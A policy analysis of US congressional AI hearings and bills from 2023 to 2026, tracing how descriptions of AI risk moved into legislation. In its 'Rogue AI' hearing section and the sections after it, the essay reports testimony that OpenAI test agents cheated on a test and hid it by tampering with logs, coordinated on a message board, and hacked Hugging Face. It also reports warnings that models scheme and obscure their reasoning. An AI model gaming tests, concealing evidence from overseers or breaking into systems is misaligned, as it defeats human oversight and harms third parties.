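A hearing may introduce a description of the problem, spread one already in use, or merely record it. Comparing members' statements, bills and news reports from before and after the testimony helps show which of these happened.

- If a hearing introduced a description, nobody in Congress or the press should have been using it beforehand. Some of them should use it afterwards, preferably while citing the testimony.
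- If a hearing spread a description, some people should already have been using it, and others who used to describe the problem differently should take it up.
- If a hearing only recorded a description, the same people should say much the same things before and after.

Proposals are easier to trace to a source than phrases. Two senators can both talk about a "race" without having heard each other, but if both want an independent body to license AI models, they may well have got the idea from the same source.

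A single dated example of earlier use can prove that a hearing didn't introduce a phrase, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it did. Timing can also mislead, because everyone may pick up the same words from a big news story in the same week. A better test would compare the language of members who attended the hearing with that of similar members who did not.

### Catastrophe and licences in 2023

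At the first Judiciary hearing, in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that a new agency license the most capable models and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety rules, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, read Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence back to him, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

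By July, Blumenthal was himself talking about AI getting out of control and the need for a regulator (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. One listener planned to note a few quotations about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, but found so many that they posted a *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* instead.

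Licensing is the best example of a proposal that these hearings spread. Academics had suggested approval schemes for algorithms years before Altman did, but he headed a leading AI company, and the outline for legislation that Blumenthal and Hawley published that September included licences from an independent body. The catastrophe language is a weaker example, because Altman's line was years old and a famous open letter had called for a pause in AI development two months before the first hearing.

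### Weak incentives in September 2024

The former insiders who testified in September 2024 put more of the blame on the companies. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, said that the company had put speed ahead of rigour and that, for long periods, hundreds of its engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, warned that a company's internal safeguards are fragile when a lot of money is at stake. David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta, called voluntary self-regulation a myth. Tech Policy Press published the transcript in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*.

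If they were right, Congress could not rely even on well-meaning developers, and the natural remedies were outside audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. Saunders's account of security was striking, but the general diagnosis wasn't new. In June 2024 he had signed an open letter warning that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Blumenthal also used part of the hearing to promote bills on election security and deepfakes, which have little to do with whether an engineer can steal a model.

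### The race with China in May 2025

Cruz opened his May 2025 hearing, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), by comparing AI policy to internet policy in the 1990s. He said Congress chose a "light touch" for the internet, deregulating telecommunications in 1996 and passing a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes two years later, while Europe chose heavy regulation. The two economies were about the same size in 1993, he said, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. Cruz argued that AI presents the same choice, and that America "has to beat China".

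This comparison is not enough to support Cruz's argument. He attributed the gap to technology and shale, but shale drilling has nothing to do with internet rules. Population growth and exchange rates also affect the relative size of economies. Even if light rules helped American internet companies, that is little evidence that such rules would prevent an AI system from helping someone make a weapon.

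Cruz complained that Joe Biden's executive order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque". He mocked colleagues who wanted federal testing and guidance for developers, and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Altman, who had called for licensing two years earlier, was the first witness to testify.

In a short passage on safety in his written statement, Altman said that artificial general intelligence would not reach its full potential unless it was safe. He loosely defined the term as AI that can tackle complex problems at a human level in many fields. He left this passage out of his spoken statement. He said Cruz had inspired him to depart from his script, told a story about growing up with a computer during the internet boom, and added, "I do not want to live in Europe either." Brad Smith of Microsoft wrote that the hearing notice "aptly" referred to an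 AI race, and he built his statement around how to win it. In both cases the chair's language influenced the witnesses, an effect that a study of how testimony influences members would miss.

Maria Cantwell, the ranking Democrat, accepted the race framing but drew different conclusions from it. She was "all for winning", which to her meant federal AI standards, research funding and checks to keep exported chips from reaching China. Smith also wanted more money for basic research, as well as a national effort to train electricians, because he thought the country would need half a million more within a decade. Talk of a race can therefore justify a good deal of government activity, as long as it helps those competing.

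### What Altman wanted in 2023, 2025 and 2026

By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position on approval before release. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a summary in which Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before releasing them. Asked about standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

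In June 2026 Altman returned to Washington, this time for private meetings. He urged Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release, according to people familiar with his message (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). He also asked for more money for the Commerce Department to test models, and for government experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons to join the work. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before full release.

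| Date | Setting | Approval before release | Government testing and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | For, above a threshold of capability | For, as part of licensing |
| May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Against | NIST standards helpful but unnecessary |
| June 2026 | Private meetings | Against | For, with more money and staff |

The 2026 position was only a partial return to that of 2023. Unlike a licensing agency, which can stop a release, an agency that only tests could find a serious danger and have no power to act on it.

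The simplest explanation for these changes is political. Altman proposed licences to a chair who was interested in a regulator, praised the free market to a chair who was hostile to regulators, and backed government testing once the White House wanted it to be voluntary. But he may also have changed his mind. By 2025 OpenAI had released several more models without a catastrophe and faced stronger competition, so delays would have looked more damaging and less necessary. In 2023 some critics suspected that he wanted licences to keep out smaller rivals. That would help explain why he proposed them, but not why he dropped them when OpenAI was much bigger and had more to protect.

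An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call in a statement about Hawley's September 2026 hearing that the company wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which could describe either mandatory approval or a modest testing programme.

### National security in June 2026

Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the House cybersecurity hearing on 4 June 2026, described AI as both a weapon and a target for theft. In an announcement from the House Homeland Security Committee, he said foreign adversaries were trying to take American AI and use it to get into critical systems. He also said AI was becoming the country's "number one offensive and defensive weapon against cyber terrorists" and that the United States had to "win this AI arms race". His opening statement, in the committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026), introduced a session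 about AI's value to both defenders and attackers.

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum made a similar point about agents that find unknown software flaws, which are useful to whoever has them. He also warned about "adversarial distillation", in which a foreign developer trains its own model on the outputs of an American one, copying the American model's abilities but not its safety protections (New Kerala, 2026).

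In these accounts, a hostile person or government causes the harm, and the AI developer is closer to a victim or an ally. The obvious remedy is to defend networks better and keep foreign rivals away from American models, and nobody has to ask what the developer did wrong. This framing poorly fit the Hugging Face hack a few weeks later, in which no outside attacker was directing OpenAI's agents.

Others drew stronger conclusions from national security concerns. At a Senate hearing on AI and telecommunications that summer, Cantwell argued that federal agencies and the national laboratories must lead the testing of frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). A witness told her that the government should test models before release because it employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, transcript).

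### Rogue agents and liability in September 2026

On 30 September, Hawley based his argument on product liability. An AI agent is a product, he said, and if a company makes it recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He asked why this shouldn't be standard American law. "If you break it, you pay for it," he added, according to Liu.

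LaCasse reported that Hawley wasn't sure AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply worried about attacks by AI agents. Hawley was also angry with the companies, complaining that their executives admit the product is out of control and then say, "But we're not responsible for it." He accused them of wanting to write their own regulations and of seeking an exemption from antitrust law, and his answer was "No, no, no." Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, so it might stop the companies from jointly agreeing to slow down.

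The standard of liability he wanted was not entirely clear. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes him as pushing for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. But the bill he had announced the day before would cover reckless design, so victims would have to show that the company had ignored a serious risk, which is much harder.

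Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, explained that people can already sue companies under state negligence and product liability law, and that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. He admired how well common-law principles adapt to new situations, but he told Liu that without a clearer statute there would be "a lot of confusing case law".

Criminal law has a bigger gap. Hacking offences usually depend on intent, and legislators wrote them with human hackers in mind. An engineer who starts a test may not intend a break-in, and the AI agent that carries one out isn't a person, so prosecutors can't charge it.

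Ohm proposed changing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that people could sue developers and deployers over an agent's attack. The act already allows some civil suits, but the plaintiff generally has to show that someone violated it, which again raises the problem of intent. He also wanted strict liability when an agent causes serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, the hearing's main example, and the company may not count as critical infrastructure, so a suit over the attack would probably depend on Ohm's change to the hacking law rather than on strict liability.

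Chris Painter of METR described that example in detail to the senators. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter said the hack was "just an offshoot" of this larger effort. He asked for more public disclosure of incidents and of what frontier models can do.

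Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the incidents "our warning shots" and said, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." He told the senators that models already engage in what he called scheming, knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. He wanted independent researchers to have employee-level access throughout development and developers to keep models' written reasoning readable. When the Democrat Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people couldn't interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than plain English. Hobbhahn said that training another model to translate would be "a very brittle solution".

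Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, compared METR's investigation to visiting Jurassic Park to look into one worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. In opening remarks he later published, he put the chance that companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10 percent. He also warned that more capable agents might hide the evidence so well that people notice "too late".

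That warning is a problem for Hawley's argument. Liability works when a victim knows about the damage, can trace it to a company and can collect the money. It can also make developers more careful because they expect to pay for damage, but the threat is weak if an agent conceals what it did or causes more damage than the company is worth. Hawley treated an agent as a defective product, which made frontier AI risk familiar to lawyers and voters but left out much of what worried the safety researchers he had invited.

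Kurt Gaudette of Dragos described an attacker who had used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI pointed the attacker towards the network that ran the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations, but the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. His example doesn't fit the framing of AI as either a scheming agent or a defective product. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" rather than necessarily inventing new attacks, a view that would have fit the June hearing.

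### Would safeguards hand China the lead?

The prospect of AI systems building their own successors led senators to discuss China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said they were "between a rock and a hard place", since slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said more bluntly, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Her colleague Rick Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life.

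Gallego doubted what he called "this whole China hypothesis". He pointed out that China severely restricts the internet and social media, and asked why it would let rogue agents run loose in an economy and society it controls so closely.

The senators were partly answering different questions. Ernst argued against a pause, but she too wanted stronger safeguards while development continued. Hawley's liability proposal would not pause development, though it might make companies slower to release a risky agent. Gallego's point is a good reason to doubt that China would have no safeguards at all. It is a weaker reply to Peters, because a government can tightly control agents at home and still develop more capable models as fast as possible.

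Kokotajlo's proposal came closest to what Ernst feared, because it would deliberately slow AI research. According to LaCasse, he argued that it would also slow China's progress. This could be true if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, as Meserole's warning about distillation suggests, but it is less likely if they can make the same discoveries themselves. The senators disagreed about how much a lead is worth. It is worth less if the leading country can't control its own systems, a possibility Ernst and Scott largely didn't address.

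Gallego's argument may have spread. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) reported that James Walkinshaw, a House Democrat, argued for talks with Beijing on 5 November by saying the Chinese Communist Party didn't want rogue agents hacking its systems and water authorities any more than Americans did. He could easily have thought of this himself, so showing Gallego's influence would require more members to repeat the argument, or at least one to credit the hearing.

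### Which descriptions called for a law

| Description | Main source of harm | Remedy it suggests | New rules for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 2023 | Very capable models | Licences and a regulator | Yes |
| Weak incentives, 2024 | Commercial pressure | Audits, whistleblower protection | Yes |
| Race with China, May 2025 | Regulation and foreign rivals | Fewer rules, more chips and electricity | No |
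| National security, 4 June 2026 | Hostile hackers and governments | Better defences, protection of American models | Not necessarily |
| Rogue agents, September 2026 | Reckless developers and poorly controlled agents | Liability, independent tests, disclosure | Yes |

In May 2025, Cruz promised a bill to remove barriers to AI and prevent "needless state overregulation". Even leaving the industry alone would take legislation, because the states would remain free to regulate it if Congress did nothing.

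The China argument could also support new restrictions. At the Senate Banking hearing on 11 June 2026, the chair, Tim Scott, said the United States could not let China gain a technological edge, and the top Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, complained about the millions of American chips going to China. Asked whether Congress should pass three bills to tighten export controls, David Feith of the Hudson Institute replied, "Yes, and kudos on the bipartisanship," according to IANS. Because those bills would restrict sales to China but not what American developers build, members who fear China can agree on them and still disagree about rogue AI agents.

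### Where the language came from

A rival explanation is that the hearings changed very little, because incidents, company statements and White House policy had already changed how people talked about AI. The dates mostly support this explanation for September 2026.

| Description or proposal | Earlier use | At the 30 September hearing |
|---|---|---|
| "Rogue" AI | A House hearing in June 2025; news reports in July 2026 | The hearing's title |
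| Independent tests of powerful models | A House bill in July 2026 | Hobbhahn's testimony |
| Hacking law and autonomous agents | A law firm's alert on 3 August 2026 | Ohm's testimony |
| Models outgrowing their controls | An article from Ted Lieu's office on 6 August 2026 | Hobbhahn's and Kokotajlo's testimony |
| AI systems as products | A bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin in 2025 | Hawley's argument |

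In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the ranking Democrat on the House China committee, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control, according to the hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025). *Congress Asks Better Questions* (thezvi) notes that at the same hearing Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about the strategic surprises that automated AI research might bring. Members were thus able to discuss loss of control even at a hearing about China, more than a year before Hawley's hearing.

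After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, the word "rogue" was widely used. It appeared in the Reuters headline *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) on 23 July. By then, House members had proposed two bills, one to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. On 3 August, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish asked in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply when the "actor" was an AI agent. Three days later, Rep. Lieu's office warned in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that frontier models get better at breaking free from their controls as they grow more capable.

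Several senators had also settled on how to describe the problem before the hearing. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Blumenthal described the agents' message board and their plan to "sacrifice" some agents as decoys, and suggested that the break-ins could be a federal crime (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). Cantwell warned of "swarms" of agents on 15 September and said Congress had "lost three years" on independent testing (Schlosser, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’*). On 24 September, six days before Hawley gave his hospital example, the Republican Todd Young warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

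People inside the AI companies also influenced the language. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that when Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, his letter to Altman cited expert warnings about existential risk, including some made that week by Anthropic researchers. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* linked the investigation to a former Anthropic researcher's remark that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

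White House policy explains more of the earlier language. A Senate subcommittee named its September 2025 hearing after the president's AI Action Plan, and Ogles cited Trump's testing order in June 2026, within days of the signing. The White House's influence on the May 2025 hearing is less clear. The hearing's title, "Winning the AI Race", came two months before the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race", but that does not show that the phrase began with the committee. Politicians had talked about an AI race for years, and Cruz was praising a policy change that Trump had already begun.

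This explanation does not easily account for disagreements among politicians who knew about the same incidents. On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The next day Hawley demanded liability, and Andy Kim, the subcommittee's top Democrat, said Congress needed to ensure such promises were not "just empty declarations".

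Sen. Hawley wanted to hold AI companies liable years before the incidents. His office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) shows that he raised company liability at the first Judiciary hearing. According to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, his 2025 bill with Durbin would have classified AI systems as products so that people could sue over harm the systems cause. The break-in gave him a far better example than he'd had before.

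## Lawmaking: did testimony move any bill?

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a liability bill about a day after the "Rogue AI" hearing, but the testimony probably didn't prompt it. Hawley had announced the bill the day before the hearing, and he had wanted to make AI companies liable since 2023.

On the lawmaking account, members learn from witnesses and change the law as a result. By 5 December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills that would put duties on frontier AI developers, and there was no report of a committee marking one up. Testimony may still have affected what members proposed, and the evidence on that is more mixed.

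### Four signs of influence

There are four signs that a hearing may have influenced a bill, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A member who took part in the hearing later introduces a bill on the same subject.
2. The text of the bill contains something that a witness proposed.
3. A committee marks up the bill.
4. The bill passes.

Introducing a bill is weak evidence that testimony mattered, because it is easy to do. Members introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, and only a few percent become law. A markup or a final vote shows that Congress took the bill seriously, but testimony may not have been the reason. Only a match between the bill's text and the testimony connects the two, so the best evidence would be a bill that matches the testimony and also reached a markup or final vote.

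When a bill follows a hearing, the timing is weak evidence that the testimony influenced it. The chair may have written the bill first and then held the hearing to promote it, as Hawley did. The same incident may have prompted both. And Congress now holds so many AI hearings that almost any AI bill will follow one.

A match between testimony and a bill's text can also be misleading. Staff often interview witnesses before a hearing, and they may invite a professor because the professor supports the chair's existing plans. The most convincing match would be a specific, unusual detail, such as a numerical threshold that only one witness had suggested and that was missing from an earlier draft.

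### What studies of other bills found

Researchers who study influence on Congress tend to pick famous bills, which are a poor guide to the thousands of others. *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, a 2005 article by the sociologist Paul Burstein and colleagues, instead used a stratified random sample of proposals from the Congress of 1989 and 1990, and measured support for each by counting sponsors and cosponsors. The AI bills discussed below are the ones that attracted press coverage rather than a random sample, so if anything they should make Congress look more active than it was.

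*Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014) reports that Burstein later found advocacy had "virtually no impact" on policy change. But that finding was based on advocacy reported in newspapers and other publications. Burstein reasoned that information might matter more when legislators ask for it, as they do at hearings. The index of Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* lists three kinds of information: how important a problem is, whether a proposed solution would work, and how the issue might affect members' re-election.

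Much of the AI testimony has been about how important the problem is. Witnesses have had less to offer on solutions, because no country has much experience licensing frontier models or holding their developers strictly liable. A senator could accept Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast about automated AI research and still have little idea whether Hawley's bill would help.

Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, tried to trace testimony directly into a bill. They studied a 2017 House bill meant to revive the plan for storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Software listed every difference between the bill as introduced and the version the committee reported. A language model grouped the edits into nine policy changes and labeled which of 112 speeches at a hearing were relevant to each.

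The model then gave each relevant speech three scores from 0 to 3: *u* for how early it raised an idea, *m* for how much it added to what others had said, and *s* for how closely it matched the new text. The speech's influence weight was *u* × *m* × *s*, with a maximum of 27. For example, a Heritage Foundation witness argued that the government should finish licensing Yucca Mountain first. Her speech scored 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 for the change on licensing.

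Testimony seemed to influence the technical provisions but not the symbolic or organisational ones. It did so mostly through how witnesses described the problem, and rarely through wording the committee copied. Bosley and colleagues took this as support for the idea that committees gather information and deliberate. They also stressed that they had studied one bill and had not yet checked the model's scores against human judgement.

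The dates are a more serious problem. The hearing took place on 26 September 2017, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee had already voted for its amended version in late June, two days after the bill's introduction. It filed the formal report in the autumn. If the changes came from the June vote, the September testimony can't have caused them, and the model's finding of influence is wrong.

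The method costs only five to ten cents for each hearing-bill pair, so it would be worth repeating with the right dates. It can't yet help much with frontier AI, because it needs a bill's text after the committee has amended it.

### From licences to a testing programme

The clearest case of influence is the outline that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published in September 2023. Both had taken part in that year's hearings. The outline included licences from an independent body, an idea Sam Altman had proposed in May, but it was not a bill, so no committee could mark it up.

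The two senators then introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call, these could include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, or serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. The testing programme replaced the independent licensing body proposed in the senators' outline.

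Testimony might also have contributed to that change. By May 2025 Altman was telling the Senate that mandatory vetting before release would be disastrous, so the senators could no longer easily cite him in support of licences. However, Republicans controlled the Senate by then, which was probably reason enough to propose something more modest.

A year later, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, which Solender quotes, they wrote that recent hacks by AI agents had removed any lingering doubts about the danger and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The passages Solender quotes cite the hacks but no testimony. Blumenthal promoted the bill again at the "Rogue AI" hearing, but there is no sign that leaders scheduled a vote.

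Hawley and Blumenthal have also worked together on issues with more obvious supporters. Another of their bills would stop AI companies from training on copyrighted works without permission and let people sue over misuse of their data, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*).

### Hawley's liability bills

The 2025 AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products, came out of concern about children more than frontier AI risk. Its Democratic sponsor, Dick Durbin, spoke of a bipartisan effort to protect children online. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* lists the Social Media Victims Law Center and the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, among the bill's supporters. Trial lawyers have an interest in making AI companies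 easier to sue.

The bill that Hawley and Murphy introduced in October 2026, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals directly with rogue agents. It would amend the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes three main provisions:

- Someone who operates an AI agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage.
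- A developer would face the same liability if it had failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could pursue operators and developers who commit hacking offences, attempt them or conspire to commit them.

Murphy added that executives might go to prison.

At the hearing, Paul Ohm had asked Congress to change the same law so that victims could sue developers and deployers. On paper, the bill therefore shows the first two signs of influence, because a hearing participant later introduced it and it contains something a witness proposed.

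The case that Ohm's testimony influenced Hawley is weaker than it looks, because Hawley had already announced on 29 September that criminal penalties for hacking would apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Ohm may have advised Hawley's staff earlier, but then the influence would have come from a private conversation rather than the hearing.

Ohm's more distinctive proposal, strict liability for the most serious harm, is not in the reported provisions. Their "should have known" standard is negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness but harder than strict liability. Hawley had referred to "reckless" design in his announcement, but that was probably a loose summary, since the bill followed only two days later. It is less likely that the standard changed in those two days.

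The reported provisions also leave out most of what the other witnesses wanted. Marius Hobbhahn asked for independent tests during development, Chris Painter for public disclosure of incidents, and Kokotajlo for limits on automated AI research. Hawley's bill would punish hacking after it happened and mostly leave companies to work out how to prevent it.

### The House bills

On 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Solender described what is probably the same bill, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, as requiring companies to build in a switch that a person can activate. This difference matters because a company's own switch doesn't help if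 the company refuses to use it.

Moran, who helped write the bill, had asked about automated AI research at the House China committee's hearing in June 2025. But the bill came more than a year after that hearing, and the hack is a much more likely cause.

Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. The bill would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. They had therefore probably worked out the main ideas before the hack, which gave them a good moment to introduce those ideas in a separate bill.

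The hack did lead to a proposed change in the bill's text. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add language on containment, meaning ways to keep an AI system inside its test environment. He also called for a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Under the lawmaking account, testimony should work this way, with new information revealing a gap in a bill and a member trying to fill it, but here the information came from the companies' disclosures.

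Speaker Mike Johnson indicated in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election.

Trahan released another proposal, the CLAIM Act, a week after the "Rogue AI" hearing. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Those third parties would include a company like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI to test its agents there. The hearing may not have prompted the proposal, since Trahan is a House member and took no part in the Senate hearing. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes the proposal as a draft, and a week is a short time to write one from scratch.

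### The private talks in the Senate

The bill with the best chance of passing in 2026 was never made public. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar ran the negotiations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) set out the bill's terms, relying on a Reuters report whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

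The bill would apply to the most capable models, and its duty of care would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

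In May 2025 Cruz ridiculed proposals for federal testing. By September 2026 he was negotiating over a power to stop a model's release and, Roll Call reported, saying he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. This was one of the largest changes of position in this period, but testimony probably did not cause it. His best-known AI hearing had featured four executives and an attack on regulation. The hacks, the warnings from AI companies' own employees and the approaching election all came after that hearing.

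The talks broke down quickly:

- Before the August recess, Cruz cancelled a planned markup because he wanted to focus on child safety.
- On 10 September, senators from both parties were hoping to introduce a bill as early as the following week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
- A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Commerce, had raised objections in public.
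- By 16 September, Congress's chance to act before the midterms had "essentially" gone, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.
- On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and that he was frustrated.

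The talks had therefore stalled before Hawley's witnesses spoke.

Private talks make it easier for senators to compromise, since they don't have to defend each concession in public. They also make it nearly impossible to tell what effect testimony had, because outsiders can't compare an unpublished draft with what witnesses said.

Companies can also reach members of Congress outside hearings. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held "dozens of meetings" with members of both parties in the weeks before the "Rogue AI" hearing, which Altman did not attend. At the hearing, Painter and Hobbhahn each had a few minutes to speak, plus whatever time senators gave them in questions. Their testimony is unlikely to have influenced the bill text more than OpenAI's meetings did.

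House members are also creating a way to get information outside hearings. In November, 26 of them, including seven Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026), the caucus plans to refine bills and to bring in developers, independent experts and officials for quick briefings after major incidents. As an informal group, it can't mark up bills, so it will still need committees or party leaders to take up its ideas.

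### Cantwell's alternative

Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations, and on 7 October she published her own framework. It matched the "Rogue AI" testimony more closely than any other proposal that autumn. She proposed continuous testing by the government and outside groups, independent audits, and mandatory reports of safety incidents, including unsafe cases of a model improving itself or building other models without anyone directing it. Hobbhahn, Painter and Kokotajlo had raised very similar concerns a week earlier.

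An aide told Roll Call that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators. A witness at a Commerce hearing that summer had given Cantwell much the same reason for government testing. That testimony may have influenced the proposal, though Altman had also privately asked for government biological weapons experts, and the drafters could easily have thought of the idea themselves.

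Earlier in 2026 Cantwell had co-sponsored a weaker bill by the Republican Todd Young, which would establish NIST's AI standards centre in law and direct it to develop voluntary tests. Senate Commerce had approved a similar bill in 2024, but it expired with that Congress. The October framework goes much further, and Roll Call links the change to growing concern about safety. However, the framework contains no legislative text and leaves the penalties to be decided later.

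### An objection and a defence bill

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, without a markup or a long debate. Cruz objected, which blocked the bill, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Two other Warner bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate and went to the House.

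Cruz may have disliked the bill itself or wanted to protect his own negotiations. Either way, a senator with his own draft could stop a rival's bill without holding a hearing or winning a vote.

Members can also use the annual defence bill to bypass the committees that usually handle AI. Congress passes one nearly every year, so members try to attach proposals that would struggle to pass alone. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the 2027 bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December, members were still considering whether to add tighter controls on chip exports, the Washington Sun reported. These controls would restrict who can buy American chips, but not how American companies develop their models.

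### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Participant introduced it after a hearing? | Witness's proposal in the text? | Markup? | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline for AI legislation, 2023 | Blumenthal, Hawley | Yes, but not as a bill | Yes, licences | No | Senators turned to other bills |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Yes, two years later | Partly, government testing | None reported | Sponsors asked for a vote, September 2026 |
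| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Durbin, Hawley | Yes, after a hearing on children | Unclear | None reported | Introduction |
| Kill-switch bill, July 2026 | Lieu, Moran | Moran, a year later | Unclear | None reported | Sponsors unveiled it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan, Obernolte | Unclear | Unclear | None reported | Member sought a September markup |
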